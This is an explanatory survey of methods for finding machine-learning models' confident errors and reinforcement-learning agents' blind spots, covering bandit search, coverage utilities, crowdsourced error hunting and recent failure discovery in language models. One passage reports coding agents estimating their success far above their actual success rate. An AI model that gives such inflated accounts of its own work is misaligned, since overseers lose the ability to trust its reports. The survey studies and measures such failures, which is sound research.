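# From Classifier Errors to Agent Blind Spots: Can Methods for Finding Unknown Unknowns Be Used on Sequential Decision Agents?

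## What counts as an unknown unknown for a classifier, and for an agent that acts?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a web page "hate speech" or "harmless". Engineers train it on examples labelled with the right answer, then run it on unlabelled inputs. Most classifiers also return a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the model favours the category it picked. With two categories, the score is the larger of the two categories' probabilities, so it ranges from 0.5 to 1.

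A classifier's known unknowns are the inputs it gets wrong with low confidence, and its unknown unknowns are the inputs it gets wrong with high confidence. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) took the terms from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, and applied them to a firm that screens web pages to keep advertisements from appearing beside hate speech. If the firm's classifier has low confidence in its label for a page, the operator can send the page to a human reviewer. But if it labels a racist page harmless with near-total confidence, no one reviews the page.

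The terms "known unknown" and "unknown unknown" are used slightly differently across papers. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) calls any example a known unknown if the model is unsure about it, even if its answer is right. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses both terms only for errors. This narrower sense suits a search for failures better, because a correct answer is not a failure even when the model is unsure of it.

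The standard example, from the same 2016 paper, is a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs but is trained on photographs showing only black dogs and white or brown cats. Nose shape and whiskers would separate the animals, but colour separates them perfectly too, so the model can learn to rely on colour. Given a photograph of a white dog, it labels the dog a cat with high confidence, and it will do the same with other white dogs. Errors with this cause share visible features, so a search can look for them among similar cases. Lakkaraju and colleagues group similar cases into partitions and use a bandit algorithm, a rule for choosing repeatedly among options whose rewards are unknown, to pick the group from which a human checks the next case.

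Defining "high confidence" requires a threshold. Lakkaraju and colleagues let whoever runs the system set it, and search only among inputs that the model assigned, with confidence above that threshold, to a category where false alarms are harmful. *FALCON-Discover* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026), a study of classifiers for tabular data, counts a wrong prediction as a confident error if its confidence is at least 0.90. This cutoff is a convention that makes a wrong answer at 0.91 an unknown unknown but not one at 0.89, so a count of unknown unknowns means little without its threshold.

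### Agents and the states they cannot tell apart

A classifier labels one input at a time, while an agent takes a series of actions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. The state is everything about the world at a given moment that matters for the task. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it observes, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward for its actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

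A car that learned to drive this way on a public road would have accidents, so developers usually train agents in a simulator, a program that imitates the real environment. No simulator does this completely. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) lists friction, air resistance, changes of light and sensor delays among the things that simulators often ignore. Some of these gaps arise because the simulator has the right variables but the wrong numbers. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (Deng, Li and Hanna, 2026) addresses the harder case, in which the simulator lacks some of the variables.

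*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) looks for the blind spots that arise from that harder case. In its example, an agent learns to steer, turn and stop in a driving simulator that has no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the agent's representation captures only part of the real state, so an ambulance and a large white car produce the same observation. The policy therefore keeps driving in both cases, which is fine behind the white car but wrong near the ambulance, where the agent should pull over.

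A cat-and-dog classifier that mislabels white dogs and a driving agent that treats an ambulance like any other large white car both fail because training did not cover something in the world. But the classifier's data included noses and whiskers, which it did not use, so adding a few photographs of white dogs to the training set might well fix the error. The driving agent has no feature that distinguishes an ambulance from a large white car. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that no amount of further simulated driving would teach it the difference, and that retraining it on real feedback could make matters worse, because correcting its response to ambulances would also change how it drives behind every large white car.

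Much larger models from 2026 also run into look-alike states. In *IntentVLA*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) built twelve simulated robot-arm tasks in which nearly identical camera images call for different next movements. A gripper holding a slice of bread looks much the same whether the bread should go into the skillet or back to the plate. A policy that received only the current image and the instruction succeeded in 9.0% of attempts on average, while their own model, which also received recent images, reached 45.8%. They designed the tasks to be ambiguous, so these figures don't measure how often such states occur in ordinary work. The missing information was in frames from shortly before, so a memory could recover it. Memory could also help in an example from Deng and colleagues, in which a simulator that describes a two-legged robot by position and velocity alone gives identical numbers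 for a steady robot and for one that has just turned too sharply and is losing its balance. Memory would not help the driving agent if no past or present observation showed any sign of the ambulance.

### When an observation is a blind spot

The formal definition, in the version by Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, needs three ingredients. The policy π turns an observation o into an action π(o). The function O turns a real state s into the observation that the agent receives there. The function A(s, a) gives 0 if action a is acceptable in state s and 1 if it is not. An observation o is then a blind spot if

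there exists a real state s with O(s) = o and A(s, π(o)) = 1.

In words, at least one real state that looks like o to the agent makes the agent's chosen action unacceptable. (Their printed formula omits the condition O(s) = o, and the sentence after it supplies the condition. It has to be there. Without it, "keep driving" would be a blind spot on an empty road because somewhere else there is a red light.)

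Several actions may be acceptable in the same state, and an acceptable action need not be the best one, so states that look alike to an agent do not by themselves create a blind spot. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that a policy that always returns the same action for the same observation can act acceptably in every state that produces that observation if and only if some action is valid in all of them. Suppose an agent cannot tell a white car from an ambulance, and slowing down is acceptable both behind the car and near the ambulance. An agent that slows down would have no blind spot there, while one that keeps its speed would. If no action is valid in all the states, every such policy has a blind spot at that observation, and only better sensors, a memory or outside help can remove it.

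The definition of a blind spot differs from that of an unknown unknown in two ways. First, it contains the phrase "there exists". A photograph has one true label, so a single answer from a reliable person settles whether the classifier got it wrong. An observation may stand for thousands of real situations, so one unacceptable action proves that it is a blind spot, but no number of acceptable ones proves that it is safe, because the next vehicle may be an ambulance. Second, it doesn't matter how often the agent acts unacceptably. Suppose that one in ten thousand of the large white vehicles on a road is an ambulance, and an agent drives on past all of them. It acts acceptably 9,999 times in 10,000 and could accurately report a confidence of 0.9999, but the observation is still a blind spot.

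The definition also contains no confidence threshold, since the policy returns an action without a confidence score. Ramakrishnan and colleagues nevertheless described blind spots in 2020 as places where an agent has high confidence and is wrong. Under the formula, an observation counts as a blind spot even if the agent wavers between two actions before taking the unacceptable one. For a classifier, a low-confidence error like this would be a known unknown. Blind spots are in this respect the wider category, so before a result about unknown unknowns is applied to agents, someone has to check whether it relied on the threshold.

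There is still a cutoff, but it concerns harm. In the experiments, an action was acceptable if its long-run value came within some margin of the best available action. The same agent in the same world can therefore have more blind spots under a strict judge, who sets a narrow margin, than under a lenient one.

### Why the model's own doubt is a poor guide

A classifier's unknown unknowns are, by definition, errors it makes with high confidence. Attenberg and colleagues argued in 2011 that active learning, in which people label the cases where the model is least confident and the model is then retrained, looks for them in the wrong place. A reviewer who starts with the least confident cases reaches the unknown unknowns last or never.

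Recent results suggest that better calibration only partly helps with confident errors. Calibration adjusts a classifier's scores until, say, answers at 0.9 are right nine times in ten. In *Lev-3B* (2026), a model that sorts computer log sessions into normal and anomalous was confident about roughly 98% of them, and only about 2% of those confident answers were wrong. Nearly all of these errors were misses, with 2,105 anomalous sessions labeled normal and 84 false alarms. Recalibration removed almost all the false alarms but left roughly 1,900 of the misses. Cenacchi and colleagues likewise found on seven datasets that ranking by confidence alone recovered few of the confident errors.

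Confidence is not worthless, and *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) shows where its use ends. VGGT is a vision model that works out how photographs of a scene fit together in three dimensions. Among the quarter of image pairs on which it was least confident, 64% of its answers were failures, and among the most confident quarter only 6%. But within each quarter the score separated failures from successes hardly better than chance. A reviewer who can check only the confident cases gets almost no help from the score in choosing among them. (A probe, a small extra model that reads VGGT's internal features, did much better within each quarter, so the information was there even though the confidence score did not express it.)

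Another reason to distrust the confidence of an agent with missing features is that it estimates its uncertainty from the same incomplete observation. If the ambulance and the white car look identical to the agent, its estimate must be the same for both. Zollo and Zemel (2025) reported in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, the first study of calibration in policies that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, that confidence and success did not match. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, tested OpenVLA, a policy of this type, on ten simulated tasks with ten starting states each, and it succeeded in 58 of the 100 runs. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.4485, where AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has lower confidence than a randomly chosen success, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Further training on records of which attempts had succeeded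 and which had failed raised the AUROC to 0.7327 but lowered the number of successful runs to 55. This improvement came from outside information about outcomes, but it was measured for one policy on one benchmark, and for whole runs, whereas a blind spot concerns a single observation.

Agents built on language models can state their confidence in words, but their estimates are too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 software tasks to three coding agents and had the same underlying models estimate whether the finished work was correct. Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 77% chance of success on average and succeeded on 22% of the tasks, while GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% and succeeded on 35%. Telling the models to look for bugs before estimating reduced their overconfidence, though they still confidently predicted success on 45%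 of the failed tasks. The experiment dates from February 2026, and newer models may do better.

So the feedback has to come from an oracle, an outside source of correct answers that is usually a human. For a classifier, the oracle returns the true category of an input. For an agent, it observes the real state and judges whether the action is acceptable there. Ramakrishnan and colleagues mention that the oracle could also be another agent with better or complementary sensors, such as a camera that registers colour where a laser scanner registers only shape.

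An oracle's time costs money, and errors are rare. Attenberg and colleagues use the example of hate speech. Suppose it makes up 0.1% of web pages and the classifier is right on 95% of pages of each kind. Then 20,000 random pages contain about 20 with hate speech, and the classifier misses one of them. To find that page, a reviewer would have to read the whole sample, including about 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged as hate speech. Waiting for errors to surface does not work either, because nobody reports an advertisement beside a hateful page that the classifier passed as harmless, whereas a credit-card customer will eventually report a fraud. An agent's errors may well surface as accidents. Researchers therefore fix a query budget, the number of times the search may consult the oracle, and judge a method by what it finds within that budget. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use theirs to train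 a second model that estimates how likely each observation is to be a blind spot, so that the agent can ask for help there.

Three things change when such a search moves from a classifier to an agent. First, a person can judge each photograph on its own, but an agent's action may be harmless after one sequence of states and wrong after another. Second, a search for a classifier's errors can pick any case from a fixed pool, whereas an agent's policy, or that of the human who takes over, determines which states come up and how often. Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave this in 2018, and again in 2020, as a reason why the bandit method does not transfer directly. Third, someone who watches an agent at work rarely judges cases that a search has selected. Instead, they interrupt the agent and supply a different action (a correction), or perform the task themselves while the agent compares its own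 choices with theirs (a demonstration).

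## How does a bandit search find a classifier's confident errors?

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed their search for people who use a classifier but cannot inspect it, such as a court that receives risk scores from a commercial program. The search needs only the label and confidence score that the classifier returns for each input. As far as they knew, nobody had automated the choice of cases before. Earlier crowd searches relied on people to think up inputs that might fool the model. Their method first sorts cases into partitions, then uses a bandit algorithm to choose among the partitions.

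### The pool and the payoff

The critical class is the label for which false alarms are harmful, and the search pool consists of every test input that the classifier gave this label with confidence above the operator's threshold. If the critical class is "cat", the pool holds the photographs that the classifier confidently labelled "cat", and the search looks for the dogs among them. Cats that the classifier labelled "dog" are not in the pool, so finding them would take another search with "dog" as the critical class.

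Each query shows one case x from the pool to the oracle. Its utility is

u(x) = 1[true label ≠ c] − γ · cost(x).

Here c is the critical class, and the bracketed term is 1 if the case is an error and 0 if not. The cost, between 0 and 1, represents the oracle's effort, and γ is its weight. In the experiments γ was 0.2 and every photograph had cost 1, so a hit scored 0.8 and a miss scored −0.2. Ten queries that find three errors then score 3 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.2 = 1.0. Since every photograph query loses the same 0.2, the highest total for a fixed number of queries comes from finding as many errors as possible. For texts, the cost rose with length from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest, so a hit scored between 0.8 and 1.

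### Two assumptions

The method assumes that errors caused by a gap in the training data lie close together, as the misclassified white dogs do. If errors were scattered at random through the pool, finding one would not help the search find others.

It also assumes that the available features can describe these clusters. The classifier may have ignored those features, as the cat-and-dog classifier ignored noses and whiskers, but the search must be able to use them. Without such features, Lakkaraju and colleagues point out, no algorithm would do better than picking cases blindly. (An agent that cannot tell an ambulance from a white car already strains this assumption.)

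### Sorting the pool into described groups

The sorting stage begins with a long list of candidate descriptions. A standard pattern-mining program finds combinations of feature values that occur often in the pool, for instance "pale background and no collar". Each candidate q then gets a weight:

g(q) = λ₁ · (feature distance within the group) − λ₂ · (feature distance to other groups) + λ₃ · (confidence distance within the group) − λ₄ · (confidence distance to other groups) + λ₅ · (length of the description).

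The λs set how much each term counts. A group gets a low weight if its members resemble each other, differ from the rest, received similar confidence scores and fit a short description. The weight includes confidence because the classifier probably used similar logic on two cases with similar features and scores, so if one is an error, the other may be too.

The algorithm must choose descriptions that together cover the whole pool at the lowest total weight. This is the weighted set cover problem, which has no known fast exact method, so the algorithm works greedily, repeatedly choosing the description that covers the most uncovered cases per unit of weight.

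Suppose a pool contains ten photographs, six of white animals and four of brown ones, and that four of the white animals and one of the brown stand against a pale background. "Pale background" covers five photographs at a weight of 1, "brown fur" covers four at a weight of 1, and "white fur" covers six at a weight of 2. Dividing photographs covered by weight gives ratios of 5, 4 and 3, so the algorithm picks "pale background" first. Of the five remaining photographs, "brown fur" covers three for a ratio of 3 and "white fur" covers two for a ratio of 1, so the algorithm picks "brown fur" next and "white fur" last. A photograph that fits several chosen descriptions goes to the group whose average member it resembles most.

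Lakkaraju and colleagues cite a guarantee that the total weight of the greedy choice is at most about ln N times the smallest possible, where N is the number of cases. This guarantee is loose, since the factor is about seven for 1,000 cases. It also requires positive weights, and because g subtracts two terms, the λs must be chosen to keep the weights positive.

### Choosing where to look next

Each group, or partition, now holds an unknown share of errors. The bandit algorithm treats every partition as a slot machine with an unknown payoff. It draws one random case from each partition and shows it to the oracle. From then on it always draws from the partition with the highest score, which is the sum of two terms:

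average utility so far, ū = (Σ θⱼ uⱼ) / n, and

a bonus for uncertainty, b = √(2 ln T / n).

In these formulas, uⱼ is the utility of the jth query in the partition, θⱼ is that query's remaining weight, n is the sum of the partition's weights, and T is the sum of n over all partitions. The bonus is large for a partition the search has rarely queried, so the search occasionally returns to it.

The weights θ are there because the search never shows the oracle the same case twice, so each query changes what is left. If a partition has ten cases and three are errors, the share of errors is 30%. After a hit, two of the remaining nine are errors (22%), and after a miss, three of nine (33%). Old results therefore become less reliable as a partition empties. Lakkaraju and colleagues set

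θⱼ = (M − k) / (M − j),

where M is the partition's original size and k is the number of queries it has received so far. In a partition of 10 cases, the result of the first query has weight (10 − 4) / (10 − 1) = 0.67 after four queries.

Discounted UCB, an older algorithm, also reduces the weight of past results, but by a constant factor at every step, whether or not the search draws from the partition. With a factor of 0.5, a result ten steps old counts for about 0.001. Under the new rule, it keeps its full weight until the search draws from that partition again. This suits a fixed pool, where only the search's own queries change a partition's contents. The rule would be wrong if cases could enter or leave for other reasons.

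In an invented example, the algorithm searches 35 photographs split into three partitions: A with 20, B with 10 and C with 5. Its budget is 20% of the pool, or seven queries. A hit is worth 0.8 and a miss −0.2, and the search breaks ties between partitions alphabetically.

| Query | Partition | Result | Score of A afterwards | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | A, B, C | miss, hit, hit | 1.28 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
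| 4 | B | miss | 1.45 | 1.47 | 2.45 |
| 5 | C | hit | 1.55 | 1.55 | 2.12 |
| 6 | C | miss | 1.60 | 1.58 | 1.56 |
| 7 | A | | | | |

After query 6, C has two of its five cases left, so its three results, hit, hit and miss, now have weights of 0.5, 0.67 and 1. The weighted average is (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.67 × 0.8 − 0.2) / 2.17 = 0.34, compared with 0.47 without the weights. Adding the bonus of 1.22 gives C a score of 1.56. A's score is slightly higher at 1.60, so the last query goes to A, the large partition that the search had not queried since its first miss.

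In a run this short, the bonus, between 1.2 and 1.8, outweighs any difference between the averages, which is at most 1. The search therefore spreads its queries fairly evenly, and it needs many queries in each partition before it concentrates on the partitions with the most confident errors.

### What the first experiments found

Lakkaraju and colleagues ran the method on four datasets. The first contained 10,000 film-review sentences sorted by sentiment, and the second contained 10,000 film-related sentences sorted into subjective and objective. They removed some subgroups from the training half of both. The third contained 50,000 Amazon reviews, with electronics reviews for training and book reviews for testing. The fourth contained 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, and its training half had only black dogs and no black cats. The confidence threshold was 0.65, and the budget was 20%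 of the pool.

The first check was whether the errors gathered in a few partitions, using entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. Errors spread evenly over four partitions have an entropy of 2 bits, and errors that all sit in one partition have an entropy of 0. The described partitions had 32 to 37% lower entropy than random partitions of the same sizes. They also had lower entropy than clusters from k-means, a standard grouping method, whether k-means used the features, the confidence scores or both. The errors did gather, but a reduction of about a third still leaves them spread across a fair number of partitions.

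The measure for the bandit stage was cumulative regret, the gap between the total utility a search collected and the total it would have collected by always drawing from the partition with the highest expected utility. The new algorithm had lower regret than random choice, greedy choice and several established bandit algorithms on the two sets of film texts and on the photographs. On the Amazon reviews, discounted UCB with a factor of 0.5 did slightly better. Unlike the new algorithm, though, discounted UCB requires an operator to guess this factor in advance, and its results depended heavily on it.

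The full method, which combines sorting with the bandit, also had lower regret than querying at random, querying the cases where the classifier was least confident, or querying the cases least like the training data. The last of these used the training data, which the full method did not. On the photographs, the search drew often from a partition of white chihuahuas until it was empty, then mostly from a partition of brown dogs. It seldom returned to a partition of white cats, which the classifier had been trained on.

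A limitation of these results is that the researchers created the clusters of errors in three of the four datasets by removing whole subgroups from the training data. Only the Amazon reviews had a shift that occurred naturally.

### Many copies of one mistake

A search that earns the same reward for every error gets no extra reward for finding different kinds of errors. Bansal and Weld (2018) made this objection in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, using photographs of cats that a classifier had labeled as dogs. Most of the first five errors found by the best possible bandit policy were mackerel tabbies near a cage, and each additional tabby earned as much as an error of a new kind would have. They added that counting errors also ignores how well the errors show the extent of a weakness, and gives an error on an unusual input the same value as one in a region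 where many inputs fall.

Lakkaraju and colleagues had seen part of this coming. They listed as future work a utility that falls once the search has found enough examples of one type. Bansal and Weld proposed to reward coverage instead:

U = Σ (confidence in x) · (similarity of x to the nearest error found),

where the sum runs over every case x in the pool. Similarity is 1 for identical cases and shrinks towards 0 with distance. The idea is that a known error tells the operator something about the classifier's behaviour on all the cases around it.

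Suppose six photographs fall into two groups of three, all with confidence 0.9, and similarity is 0.9 within a group and 0.1 between groups. The first error found has a value of 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2.79. A second error in the same group adds only 0.09, because the first nearly covered it, while one in the other group adds 2.25. A simple count of errors would be the same for either find.

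The coverage utility has diminishing returns, since an error never adds more to a large set of finds than to a smaller set contained in it. A greedy search that knew where all the errors were would therefore come within a constant factor of the best possible coverage. No real search knows this, so the method estimates it. It starts from a guess based on the classifier's confidence, and after each query it updates the estimated error rate of the cluster concerned:

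new estimate = (λ · first guess + errors found in the cluster) / (λ + queries in the cluster).

With a first guess of 0.2, λ = 2, and two errors in three queries, the estimated error rate becomes (0.4 + 2) / 5 = 0.48. The search then queries the case with the highest product of estimated error rate and expected gain in coverage. The guarantee does not cover this version, which may use a query on a case the classifier got right and gain nothing.

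On the same four tasks, the greedy method collected more coverage than the bandit algorithm. The table also shows its coverage as a share of what the greedy search collects when given every error.

| Dataset | Gain over the bandit | Share of the all-knowing greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 24.1% | 63.1% |
| Film-review sentiment | 42.7% | 58.8% |
| Amazon reviews | 41.9% | 73.5% |
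| Cats and dogs | 46.4% | 48.3% |

Lakkaraju and colleagues had not released their code or data, so Bansal and Weld rebuilt both for their comparison, with k-means clusters in place of the described partitions. They also scored the bandit on a goal it was not built for. To compensate, they let it choose a cluster by its own rule and then take the case in that cluster with the highest expected coverage. It still did worse than asking about the least confident cases, which they expected because the bandit assumes that rewards do not shrink as it finds more similar errors. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of goal matters a great deal, but it gives less evidence about which algorithm is better at finding errors.

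### Errors that the confidence score had already announced

Later re-runs cast doubt on both methods. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 cases from each of the datasets that Bansal and Weld had published, and allowed 100 queries per sample. On all four datasets, querying the least confident cases in the pool collected more coverage than the greedy coverage method did, the reverse of the original finding. They attribute this to the coverage formula, which multiplies similarity by the confidence of the surrounding cases and not by the confidence of the error itself, so a low-confidence error, which is easy to find, adds a lot of coverage if confident cases lie nearby.

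Their broader objection applies to the bandit as well. Predictions made with a confidence of 0.7 should be wrong 30% of the time. If the threshold is 0.65 and the scores are accurate, the pool contains many errors that the operator should have expected, and finding some of them reveals no weakness. Maurer and Bennette therefore divide the number of errors found by the number expected from the confidence scores, and call the result the standardized discovery ratio. If 50 queries have an average confidence of 0.8, the expected number of errors is ten, so finding ten gives a ratio of 1 and finding 30 gives a ratio of 3.

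The ratio is a good test of the claim that errors cluster. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs "cat" with confidence 0.9 and is wrong on 100 of them, all white dogs. Its confidence is accurate on average, so random queries would give a ratio near 1. A search that found the white dogs and kept querying them would approach a ratio of 10. If a search's ratio is near 1, either there was no such cluster or the search didn't find it within its budget.

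Maurer and Bennette proposed a third utility, which rewards an error more the more confident the classifier was. The reward is ln(1 / (1 − confidence)), or about 1.05 for an error at 0.65 confidence and 4.6 for one at 0.99. A penalty for distance between the pool and the errors found keeps the search spread out. On the cat-and-dog photographs, the median ratio of their search was 1.6 times that of the bandit and 1.2 times that of the coverage method. On the two sets of film texts, where the classifier was most overconfident just above the threshold, all the methods did about equally well.

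The bandit did about as well as random choice in a follow-up, *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020). The study recalibrated three image classifiers and ran each search 1,000 times with 50 queries, on random pools of 2,000 cases. The bandit, the coverage method, the least-confident search and random choice all had ratios near 1 on cats and dogs and on photographs of shoes. On photographs of faces, all four had ratios of nearly 2, but the classifier there was badly overconfident.

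The paper's own search did better. It measures how much an image has to change before the classifier changes its answer, and picks images that need less change than others with the same confidence. On the cat and dog images, it found errors at four times the predicted rate after 20 queries and more than twice the predicted rate after 50.

The experiment is a limited test of the bandit for two reasons. Its budget was 50 queries in a pool of 2,000, or 2.5%, which is an eighth of the share Lakkaraju and colleagues allowed, and a bandit needs queries to learn which partitions contain many confident errors. An operator with little money for labels would have a similarly small budget, though. The experiment also used Bansal and Weld's bandit code, which partitions the pool with k-means, so it did not test the original partitions, which come with descriptions.

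Bennette and colleagues also report that all the searches spread about equally widely over the pool, and conclude that the bandit was probably not just finding near-copies of one mistake. But they measured the spread of the cases queried, not of the errors found, so the bandit could have searched widely and still found most of its errors in one small part of the pool.

### Groups of errors since 2025

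Much of the recent work is called slice discovery, where a slice is a group of similar inputs on which a model does badly. *BehaviorBox* (2025) describes the usual approach, which clusters examples by a model's learned internal representations and looks for clusters with many errors. Most such methods start with a set of errors that someone has already identified, which is where the bandit search finishes. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) limits the number of queries, as the bandit search does. Its method starts from examples with known correct labels and uses active learning to choose a few to query for slice membership. The experiments test it on toxic text detection.

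The descriptions of each group have changed too. The 2017 partitions were described by features that the searcher could see, which may be unrelated to how the classifier decided. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a model that first predicts human-readable concepts and then derives its answer from them, and it explains each group of errors through those concepts. It can therefore separate groups in which the model got a concept wrong from groups in which every concept was right but the combination was rare. The method requires training this extra model.

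Language models often have no ready pool of inputs to sort, because users can type anything. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has one language model write test questions for another and uses a bandit rule to steer the writing. The search arranges past questions in a tree and extends the one with the highest score, which is the share of its follow-up questions that the target model failed plus a bonus for being little explored. It also chooses between asking for topics unlike anything covered so far and asking for small variations on a question already in the tree. Only questions with checkable answers count.

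Their stated goal addresses the objection about copies by counting at most m failures of each kind. With m = 5, twenty failures of one kind count as 5, while five failures of each of four kinds count as 20. They could not optimize this goal directly, so the rule that picks the next question still rewards every failure equally, however many similar ones the search has collected. Variety has to come from the mode that seeks new topics. Starting from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the search produced questions that two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, got wrong 38% and 86% of the time, respectively.

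A simpler rule can also work when there is a pool to search. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, searched 28.8 million paragraphs of Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions about a paragraph, and if the target model got more than half of them wrong, the search moved on to similar paragraphs. The search dropped a starting paragraph if those it led to proved too easy. On average, the models tested got 38% of the questions wrong, compared with 30% for the same number of questions from AutoBencher, an earlier automatic method. This is some evidence that large language models' errors cluster by topic even when researchers have not removed anything from the training data.

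Neither search uses the target model's confidence, so both find errors in general rather than unknown unknowns specifically. Language models are also harder to test. One query is enough to test a classifier on one case, but a language model may answer a prompt safely five times and badly on the sixth. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) takes prompts that produced no failure in a few attempts and predicts which are worth more attempts. On AIR-Bench, a set of safety prompts, concentrating the remaining attempts on those prompts found more hidden failures.

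When a search has used up its budget, the tester still doesn't know how many kinds of failure it missed. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use "unknown unknowns" for failure modes that have not yet appeared in testing, whatever the model's confidence. They compute an upper bound on the chance that the next case will reveal a new failure mode. The bound stays valid even if the tester checks it after every case and stops when it looks low enough. They tried the method on records of people working with coding agents, which an AI judge had sorted into 538 kinds of failure. When every session had a reliable label, bringing the bound below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average.

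Li and colleagues sampled at random, but their guarantee also holds for uneven sampling if the tester knows how much more or less often each kind of case comes up in testing than in use, and if no kind is tested far too rarely. The 2017 bandit fails this condition because it always draws from the partition with the highest score, leaving the others no chance of being sampled on that turn. Drawing a quarter of the cases at random from ordinary use would fix this, because no case would then be more than four times rarer in testing than in use. Li and colleagues warn that their bound covers how often new failures occur, not how much harm they do, so a failure rare enough to escape testing could still be disastrous.

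## What do crowds find that a bandit cannot?

A bandit search finds only errors that are already in its pool. If the pool contains no web pages that attack dwarves, no order of queries will reveal that the hate-speech filter lets such pages through. Attenberg and colleagues mention hatred of dwarves and of data miners as real forms of hate speech. Both are much rarer than racism, so even a large random sample will probably contain neither. But a person who thinks of the possibility can look for such a page on the web or write one.

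People can also apply their intuition to a fixed pool. Aroyo and Paritosh described a public contest of this kind, CATS4ML, in 2021. Participants searched Open Images, a large public collection of labelled photographs, for pictures that would fool image classifiers on any of 24 chosen labels. An entry scored if human raters disagreed with the average score that several models gave the label, so the contest favoured mistakes that many models share. A contestant could choose photographs that no algorithm would have picked, but could not add a new one. (The post appeared while the contest was still open and reports no results.)

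### Paying people to beat a classifier

In the 2011 system *Beat the Machine*, paid workers searched the web for pages that a classifier would get wrong. Attenberg and colleagues built it because random checks turn up about one missed hate-speech page per 20,000 pages checked. (Their text gives the classifier a "95% error rate", but the arithmetic requires 5%.) Confident misses are rarer still. They wrote that, with a capable model, it may take millions of samples from its high-confidence predictions to reveal a single error.

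The early designs failed. In the first, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, submitted web addresses and earned one cent for every five, plus up to 50 cents for each page the classifier had got wrong. Trusted human judges took from a few minutes to a few hours to decide the right answer, and meanwhile the workers couldn't tell whether they were doing well.

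The team then showed workers the classifier's answer immediately. A worker who disagreed could submit the page for provisional points, which became money when the judges confirmed the error. But workers sent mostly harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hate speech, because these were far easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some cheated by submitting random URLs and always claiming the classifier was wrong.

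The next design split the work into two tasks, one for offensive pages that the classifier passed as harmless and one for harmless pages that it flagged. In the task for missed offensive pages, the system could immediately reject any page that the classifier clearly flagged. Finally, the team tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. A page that it got wrong with nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one that it got wrong at 75% earned proportionally less. Workers also received a small bonus for pages that the classifier got right but was unsure about, for example at 60%. (Maurer and Bennette's utility for confident errors, seven years later, follows the same idea.)

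Attenberg and colleagues tested the final design on two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. They compared it with the usual quality check, in which reviewers split the range of confidence scores into equal bands and inspect the same number of pages from each.

| Classifier | Errors among pages that workers submitted | Errors among pages in the usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | more than 25% | 16% |
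| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |

A quarter of the errors that workers found were pages the classifier had passed as harmless with 100% confidence. The usual check mostly found errors on pages where the classifier was close to switching its answer.

The two columns count pages differently. Workers saw the classifier's answer before they submitted a page, so they could drop the pages it got right, and the dropped pages don't count. The usual check counts every inspected page. The table therefore overstates how often a worker's first guess succeeded, but it is a fair measure of how many errors the judges find for the time they spend, since they look only at submissions.

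To see whether the workers' errors were isolated cases, the team trained a new model on the pages they had found, to separate missed offensive pages from harmless ones wrongly flagged. The model did well on pages held back from training, so the errors had features in common. But it did poorly on the errors from the usual check, and a model trained on those did poorly on the workers' errors. The crowd and the usual check had evidently found different kinds of errors.

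This supports the bandit search's assumption that confident errors cluster, but the clusters may partly reflect how people look for errors. Someone who has just earned 50 cents for one page will probably look for another like it, and the tenth page of a kind paid as much as the first. Bansal and Weld's objection to the bandit, that it earns full reward for many copies of one mistake, applies to this crowd too. In a longer version of the work, published in 2015, Attenberg and colleagues still paid in proportion to the size of the model's error.

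### Showing workers the rule to break

Workers in *Beat the Machine* saw the classifier's answers but had no explanation of how it reached them. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) provided one. Its method starts from the same pool as the bandit search, the cases that the classifier confidently assigned to the critical class. A decision-tree algorithm then learns short rules that separate these cases from all others. One rule might be that the classifier confidently labels a film review positive if it contains "best" but not "bad". Each case falls under at most one rule.

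A worker sees a case from the pool along with its rule. If the classifier got the case wrong, the worker reports it, and the search has found an unknown unknown just as the bandit would. If the classifier got it right, the worker has to rewrite the case so that its true label changes while the rule still holds. For example, the worker might change the review "the best thriller of the year" to "the best part of this thriller is the closing credits", which contains "best", lacks "bad" and is negative. If the classifier still labels it positive with high confidence, the rewritten review is an unknown unknown. A worker who can't find a suitable change may reject the case.

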